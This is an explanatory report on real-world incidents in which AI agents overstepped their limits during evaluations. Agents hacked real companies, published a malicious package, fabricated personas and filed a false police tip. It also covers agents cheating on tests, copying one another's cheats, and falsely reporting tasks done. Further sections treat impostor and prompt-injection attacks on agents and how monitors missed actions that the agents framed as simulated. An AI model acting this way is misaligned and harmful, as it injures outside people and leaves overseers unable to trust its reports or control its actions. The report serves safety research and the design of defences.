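In the Anthropic incidents, Claude already had access to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped through software flaws. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic counts these six runs as three incidents.

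The runs were capture-the-flag exercises that a company called Irregular had built for Anthropic. Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and Claude could reach the internet. The prompt also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

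The earliest of these runs was in April, and neither company noticed the open connection until the review in July. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed the intrusions either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that doesn't measure how rarely Claude attacks real systems. Anthropic intended most of its cybersecurity evaluations to run without a connection, and a run without a working connection couldn't have produced an incident however badly the model behaved.

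### How the three models responded

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. After failing to find the flag in the intended place, the model found the real company's website and attacked it. In all four runs, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the site was real but continued the attack. It mostly assumed that a company it could reach from the exercise must be part of the exercise. It downloaded users' data and, in one run, apparently deleted someone's account.

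Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, the correct year.

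The third model was an internal research model. Its target machine shut down partway through the run, so it searched elsewhere, concluded that the internet it had found was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic found it somewhat reassuring that its newest model had stopped without anyone telling it to, and that the others had acted on false information Anthropic had given them. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

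### Anthropic's change of view

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later on 31 August, still attributes the incidents to poor operational security but adds two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It also acknowledges that the July report relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

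The September assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for quitting didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run, but it also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

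One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that the PyPI run involved real systems. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly described only 1% that way. Some of that gap arose because nobody had asked Mythos 5 to judge each result while it worked. But it had described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so it wasn't simply ignoring the issue.

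Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the July explanation. Researchers added evidence that the internet was real and restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading the package. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a false belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the planned upload every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays.

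The research model's decision to stop now looks more like luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so extra evidence of this made no difference. A notice that access wasn't permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining access was reading. A direct prohibition from the user cut the share to zero.

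All of these replays began partway through a run, with the model's earlier misconduct already in its input. In the longer replays, another model simulated the tool results. The replays are better evidence of which changes affect the model's behaviour than of how often that behaviour would occur in ordinary use. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

### Deliberate internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

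The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Its agents also acted against real people in July, but AISI had deliberately given them internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the agents needed it to download tools, and that a human attacker would have it too. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their own tests.

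AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at a hacking exercise. In ten attempts, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, included such actions. This figure is more useful than one in 23,500 because every run had a working connection, though it comes from a single exercise.

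In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment, so that sandbox helped. AISI's own sandbox, a virtual machine, worked as designed. No agent tried to break out of it, and none needed to in order to reach real systems.

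AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. In others, the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside the exercise.

In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The full study is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026). When a long-running agent's input gets too long, the agent writes itself a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

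After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section that told it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays (12%). With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

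These results suggest that an agent's own account of how it would behave in a difficult case is poor evidence for deciding whether to give it more access. Five other models also attacked in situations where, when questioned separately, they said that doing so would hurt someone. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the models, including Mythos 5.

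Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but many human programmers have such files too. All the invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Careless reasoning alone should have produced some errors in the other direction.

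### How other models behaved in replicas

Anthropic and AISI both built simulated versions of these incidents to test other models. The first two columns of figures come from Anthropic and the last from AISI. A dash means the model has no figure for that test.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other technical work | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
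|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | – |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both hacking exercises. Anthropic also describes it as the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's figures.

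The rates depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 scored 33% in Anthropic's exercise and 0.3% in AISI's. Anthropic counted any of several acts, including faking an identity, while AISI's figure covers only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic's exercise also could not be solved within its stated limits, and an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 4.8's 8% rate in AISI's test may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

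AISI also tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles when it held back, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might overcome those obstacles.

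### The false police tip

Tests other than hacking exercises can also affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several milder cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

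Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Claude's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. Whoever writes such a list has to foresee every kind of harm, and a false murder tip is easy to miss. An allowlist would have been safer here. If it had let the agent's browser open pages but not submit anything, Claude couldn't have sent the tip, even if nobody had foreseen it.

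In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal impact. But it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

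### New rules for test environments

Anthropic's August post sets out rules for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic follows the same rules. They apply to cybersecurity evaluations, but most would also have helped in Haiku's browsing test.

Testers must confirm before each evaluation that the environment is isolated. By default, its only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service should stay outside the environment. Checking the agent's own machine isn't enough. A tester who tried to open a website from that machine might have caught only Opus 4.7's direct connection. The research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise.

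Anthropic therefore also wants testers to have the model look for a way out of the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape. The test should run under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester instructs the model to stop and report if it escapes.

Testers must also confirm that the task can be solved. This is meant to prevent what happened at OpenAI, where agents stuck on unsolved tasks looked for other ways to get the flag. A check at the start may not be enough, because a task can become impossible later. The research model's target was set to run for only 24 hours, while the runs in these incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

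A working way to give up would help keep models from reaching real systems when a test environment fails. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but its command didn't work. If the command had worked, the model might never have reached anyone else's machine.

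The prompt must state which targets and actions are in scope, and it must phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the isolation fails, the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat every website it finds as fake. The instruction still applies if the connection is live. It also makes a violation easier to recognise, since a model that opens a website has disobeyed it whether or not the model treated the site as real.

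However, instructions become less effective as the model keeps working. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 55% when the model worked for one turn after the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the PyPI run, so a limit stated only at the start would have come long before most of them. The harness could repeat the limit at every turn, but even a reminder immediately before the action failed 10% of the time.

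The last rule is to monitor each run live, alerting a person and ending the run if the agent leaves its scope. Anthropic's new classifier also blocks the action before it takes effect. How much a monitor catches depends heavily on what it reads. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run, because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked 66%.

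Monitors sometimes need to see a model's reasoning. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, and auto mode would have blocked just 7% of its actions. Running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it would cover both cases but produce more false alarms. OpenAI's new requirement to monitor reasoning in its evaluations has the same weakness if the monitor relies only on reasoning.

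AISI has made similar changes. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. These controls make the tests less realistic, since an agent that can't download ordinary tools may look less capable than it is. As a compromise, testers can host an internal copy of the software packages an agent needs, but agents at OpenAI used such a copy to get out of their sandbox.

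### When a model suspects a test

A model can suspect that its surroundings are simulated or that someone is testing its conduct, and the two suspicions seem to have opposite effects. Suspecting a test gives the model a reason to behave well, while suspecting a simulation gives it a reason to think an attack would hurt nobody. In Anthropic's replica, every run with a severely harmful act included reasoning that treated something as fake.

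In AISI's hacking exercise, the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of the model's conduct, appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It appeared much more often in the reasoning of newer Claude models, which also attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests.

In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs in AISI's exercise, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people, though the attacks were still outside the limits of its task.

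An alignment test could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model suspects it is being tested. As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, and never where it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, it misbehaves in 3% of runs overall. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time regardless of what it suspects would get the same score. In production, where suspicion is presumably rarer, the first model could misbehave up to ten times as often as the second.

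Testers could look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but these would be few, about 20 in 200. If all 20 were clean, the failure rate could still be up to 14%, by the formula used earlier for Microsoft's agent. This limit also assumes that a model always writes down its suspicions.

More realistic tests would help, but models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that its models' reasoning treats the setting as simulated in 0.76% of cases in internal use, where the work is real. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as evidence of a fault even when the model says that nothing is real, because it may say the same about a live system. PocketOS's agent made a similar mistake in ordinary work when it guessed that deleting the volume would affect only staging.

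## How far the intern comparison holds

A new intern might have made the same guess as PocketOS's agent. People who compare agents to interns usually claim that agents know little about the organisation, try too hard to finish and have more access than they have earned. The cases support all three claims but also include failures that no intern could have caused.

### Where it fits

Palo Alto Networks' *Why Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review* describes a hypothetical junior engineer with administrator access whose boss asks them to "clean up some of the old stuff in the dev environment". The engineer deletes hundreds of cloud resources without meaning any harm. CTO Advisor's *Two Escapes, One Problem* describes a similar real incident, in which the writer's agent did some lab work in an AWS account correctly, then deleted an unrelated storage bucket while tidying up. The writer lost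 nothing important and accepts the blame for never limiting the agent's credentials.

The evidence for the eagerness is better. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and measured how often they did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. According to Rashidi, the study covered 500 scenarios, four agent products and six models in about 7,500 runs. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed that statement. Agents built to ask before continuing overstepped less often.

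This result also shows a way agents differ from interns. An intern asked to tidy a cupboard doesn't need to be told that the safe is off limits. Qu and colleagues suspect that agents given an explicit scope match its wording instead of working out the limits of the task. If so, a test that always states the scope will make an agent look safer than it is with ordinary users, who rarely state one.

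Overeagerness also seems to be common outside tests. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026) describes a monitor that has analysed about a million coding tasks at Google DeepMind. Most of the events it flagged came from agents misunderstanding a request or trying too hard to meet it, not from hostile intent.

The point about access is the strongest, though it is more about the employer than the agent. Authensor (2025) points out that a new employee at least arrives with references and legal accountability. An agent has neither, and often gets administrator access as soon as someone installs it.

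### Speed, skill and consequences

In September, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An intern deleting one file a second by hand would have needed more than 13 hours, and someone would probably have asked what they were doing. An intern can do damage just as fast with a single bad command, but people tend to hesitate or ask someone before running the next one, while an agent sends it immediately.

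Supervision that is adequate for an intern can therefore be too slow for an agent. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly delete messages from her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) cites a finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, wants a response to agents within minutes. A response that fast would still have been too late for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

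An intern's inexperience also protects the employer. If an intern's password stops working, they usually have to ask for a new one because they don't know another way in. When this happened to Microsoft's agent, it rebuilt the login procedure. O'Reilly's *Posthuman We All Built Agents Nobody Built HR* credits agents with "deep, native fluency with software systems", and OpenAI's agents found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Relying on nobody knowing where a password is stored, or how an internal service works, may protect an employer from an intern but not from an agent.

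Most interns are also careful about deleting things because they could lose their job or a reference. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, so the consequences fall on people. Clinton holds whoever is at the keyboard accountable for what an agent does with their credentials. Holding that person accountable gets harder when the agent uses their identity in systems they aren't watching.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

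An intern normally knows who the boss is. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also contact it by email or on Discord, a chat service.

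The agents ran on OpenClaw, each in its own virtual machine, with memory that lasted between conversations. They could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. The virtual machines kept the agents off the researchers' personal computers, but much of the harm happened through email and chat.

The agents did most of what strangers asked unless it looked openly harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got an agent named Ash to give him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Ash then supplied the full text of nine unrelated ones. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the stranger asked for it.

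A researcher also changed their Discord display name to match Ash's owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash checked the account's ID and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its own memory and settings files on request, and let the researcher reassign administrator access.

People fall for fake bosses too, and new staff are an obvious target. But an intern who caught an impostor in one room would still be suspicious when the same person tried again next door. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from the new channel. Shapira and colleagues trace the wider problem to agents' lack of a reliable way to tell whom they serve. OpenClaw's instructions name an owner, but the model can't verify that a message comes from that person.

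Another researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a shared set of rules that the researcher could edit at any time. The researcher later added harmful instructions, such as one to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but complied in every case after some rewording. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked.

### Reports of success that were false

The agents sometimes reported finishing work they hadn't done. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner told it a secret by email, then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for that, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website and had to reinstall the email software.

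An intern might also lie about finishing a job, or mistakenly believe it was finished. In either case, the remedy is to check the system itself, which is how Lemkin found that his data was recoverable. Shapira and colleagues add that a false report can mislead whoever acts on it next, including another agent.

Reuth Mirsky, who co-wrote the study, has proposed a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out a well-defined part of a task. At level 3, it also notices when a situation is beyond its ability and hands over to a person. The study puts its agents' understanding at level 2 but their actions at level 4, since they could install software and change their own configuration. The agents often stopped to ask for detailed instructions, but they couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them.

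Employers accept that an intern knows very little because they expect the intern to know when to ask. The comparison has a serious problem if an agent lacks this ability. Someone else then needs to decide in advance which actions require a person.

The study can't show how often these failures happen, because it was a search for examples that didn't estimate failure rates or record every failed attempt. The setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is that its agents aren't meant to serve several people and shouldn't be directly accessible to strangers. Both models are now old. No human interns faced the same tricks, so the study can't show that a person would have done better.

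The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher presented the request. An agent rejected more than 14 variations on false claims of authority.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that build on one another's work, whereas the intern comparison usually makes people picture a single intern. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads in such teams. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for each round it worked.

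Each agent got a programming problem with a test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't finish was supposed to stop and explain why. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running on the same model into teams that shared a file of everyone's earlier submissions. An automatic checker marked a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the file held only honest work.

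Testing agents one at a time would miss cheating that spreads between them. By a rough calculation, if 16 agents worked separately and each had a 7% chance of cheating, about one would cheat. If the checker accepted that cheat and the other 15 then saw it, about 14 of them would cheat in the next round.

In the first round, when the shared file was empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with four of 68 team agents that weren't given it. A manager could easily write such a sentence without seeing any harm in it.

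Catching the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer running on the same model approved only one of 172 cheats, so a model can be good at spotting a fault that it also has. But 172 agents then saw the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them still cheated.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat could act as permission, and that it also shows the agent a method that works. Labelling a cheat as accepted clearly matters. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when they were told in a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. Most agents still copied it, so the working method probably matters too.

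Interns also pick up bad habits from colleagues. Vaid's predictions came from research on people, who are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it without consequences. The intern comparison therefore still holds when agents copy each other, but it misleads anyone who judges an agent by how it behaves on its own. The habit can also spread much further among agents. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

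Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. With one cheater and no labels in the file, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. Once the checker had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before a system marks anything as accepted.

These results may not apply to every model or task. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, all the work was programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Another study that Vaid cites found that a different Claude model copied far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models copy more probably depends on the setting.

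Passing a faulty test is also much less serious than breaking into a company. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading one another's messages, which looks like the same kind of influence. A company that plans to run agents in a team should test them where they can see other agents' work, including some that breaks the rules.

### Lessons that don't last

An intern who has caused one accident usually takes more care next time. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Mira moved a file for a researcher, and another agent, Doug, warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira announced a "lesson learned" and promised to refuse in future. Shapira and colleagues couldn't find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so the promise might not have outlasted the conversation.

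Even a saved lesson is only an instruction, which an agent can ignore, as Replit's did.

Forgetting can also be useful. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting a new session therefore seems to remove most of this bad habit, which an employer can't do overnight with an intern.

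Replacing the model causes a different problem. The new model usually inherits the old one's permissions, because these belong to the agent's account, whereas a new intern doesn't inherit the last one's promotions. In November 2025, Anthropic moved an agent that helps with security incidents from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. The agent could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents, and according to Clinton, the company changed nothing except the model.

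During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before the responsible engineer had arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production, so no harm followed. But the older model had never done this, and nobody would have expected it from that model's good record. Permission to post in Slack had also given the agent a way to get code written. Clinton advises setting limits on an agent's access that don't depend on what the current model can't do.

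### An insider, a contractor or untrusted software

Other comparisons suggest different controls:

| Picture of the agent | Controls it suggests | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Little access at first, supervision, promotion in steps | Speed, expert skill, many copies with the same faults |
| Powerful insider | Own identity, full logs, independent checks, an emergency stop | Most failures involve no bad motive |
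| Outside contractor | A defined job, temporary access, inspection of the result | The agent has no liability and may pass work to others |
| Untrusted software | A sandbox, egress controls, no valuable credentials | The agent needs real access and can look for ways around limits |

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues for comparing models to insiders in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He writes that any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", even if it isn't malicious, so companies should assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start. The tone differs markedly from that of Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025), which recommended treating AI as "a teammate, not a threat".

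Comparing an AI agent to an insider corrects what the intern comparison implies about skill. A company might relax its controls as an intern becomes more competent, but a more competent insider can do more damage. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that ability and authority are separate questions, so a bank doesn't let even a brilliant analyst sign for its money.

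Nadella also wants no model to be solely responsible for checking its own work, which deals with shared faults. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents correctly rejected an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's Discord account, but they checked the claim by asking that same account. Their agreement added little because both had made the same mistake. Using a different model as the checker would make a shared mistake less likely, though two models can still have the same fault.

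The insider comparison fails on motive. *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (WorkOS, 2026) accepts the comparison for access and speed of response but not for motive, citing Google DeepMind's finding about overeagerness. A security team watching for grudges or secret payments would have noticed nothing before the PocketOS deletion. The emergency brake Nadella proposes (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*) works only if someone pulls it in time. It could have shortened OpenAI's incident, which lasted days, but not the PocketOS deletion, which took seconds.

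A contractor normally gets access for one job and loses it afterwards, and the client inspects the work before accepting it. These practices are good for agents too. Ayende's *AI Agents Security* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent works on behalf of a user, has only that user's rights, and can change things only through the same interface as the user, with the usual checks and records. In its example, a shopping agent can see one customer's orders and add items to the cart. The arrangement works well there because a shopper, unlike an engineer with production access, can't do much harm.

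A human contractor can be sued, and a contract can forbid subcontracting, but an AI agent may pass its access on without anyone's agreement. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used Claude to sort problem reports from the public. An attacker hid an instruction in a report's title, then used several other flaws to get a malicious package into an official update. The update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

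Treating an agent as untrusted software leads most directly to a sandbox. People don't take an unknown program's past good behavior as a reason to trust it, or give it a password to test it. Nadella draws on the same tradition, citing a rule from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions.

But an agent differs from most software. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* explains that an ordinary automated account does what it is coded to do, while a well-crafted message can redirect an agent. Reviewing an agent's code therefore reveals much less about what it will do. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents Human or Non Human* wrongly describes agents as strictly following instructions, since Yue's agent and Lemkin's both ignored clear ones.

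People who think of agents only as software may also neglect controls that help. A warning in a team chat would have no effect on a virus, but it sharply reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. And a sandbox can't keep out the private data that an office agent needs for its work.

### Does it lead people to least privilege?

Defenders of the intern comparison can reply that they never meant it to describe a mind. OAG uses it to remind companies of a rule they already apply to junior staff but forget when they install an agent. The Integrated Intelligence's *The intern moves at the speed of light* accepts that agents are much faster than interns and can't reliably tell data from commands, but still finds the comparison useful. Employers keep an intern from doing damage by controlling what the intern can reach, and "a sterner induction talk" can't replace those controls.

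The intern comparison is a useful way to start thinking about agent access. It needs no technical knowledge, and it shows why giving an agent administrator access on its first day is reckless. The writer at CTO Advisor who called agents "brilliant interns" correctly identified the fault as a credential with too many permissions.

The intern comparison doesn't reliably lead there, because people also associate interns with training and supervision. Palo Alto Networks blames its imaginary engineer's accident on a lack of context, guardrails and supervision, and calls for a performance review in its title. Graphiant argues instead that nobody would replace their software deployment system with an intern, so they shouldn't replace it with an agent either. That is sound advice for any task that must work the same way every time, but it's about whether to use an agent at all.

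The comparison also makes people think about the access they hand over, when the danger may come from access the agent can find. Someone at PocketOS could have followed the comparison by giving the agent a routine task in staging and no production password, and the forgotten token would still have been on the machine. Few employers worry that an intern will search old files for a password and use it within seconds, so few would think to check for one beforehand.

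An intern's permissions normally match a role and last for months, but an agent's needs change with each request, so least privilege also means something narrower for an agent.

Clinton describes a review that doesn't compare the agent to anything. Anthropic's security team asks what untrusted material an agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether the company can see what it does. These questions are harder to remember than the intern comparison, and the review is still only as good as the team's answers. The team asked them about its incident agent but didn't foresee that a message in Slack could trigger another agent.
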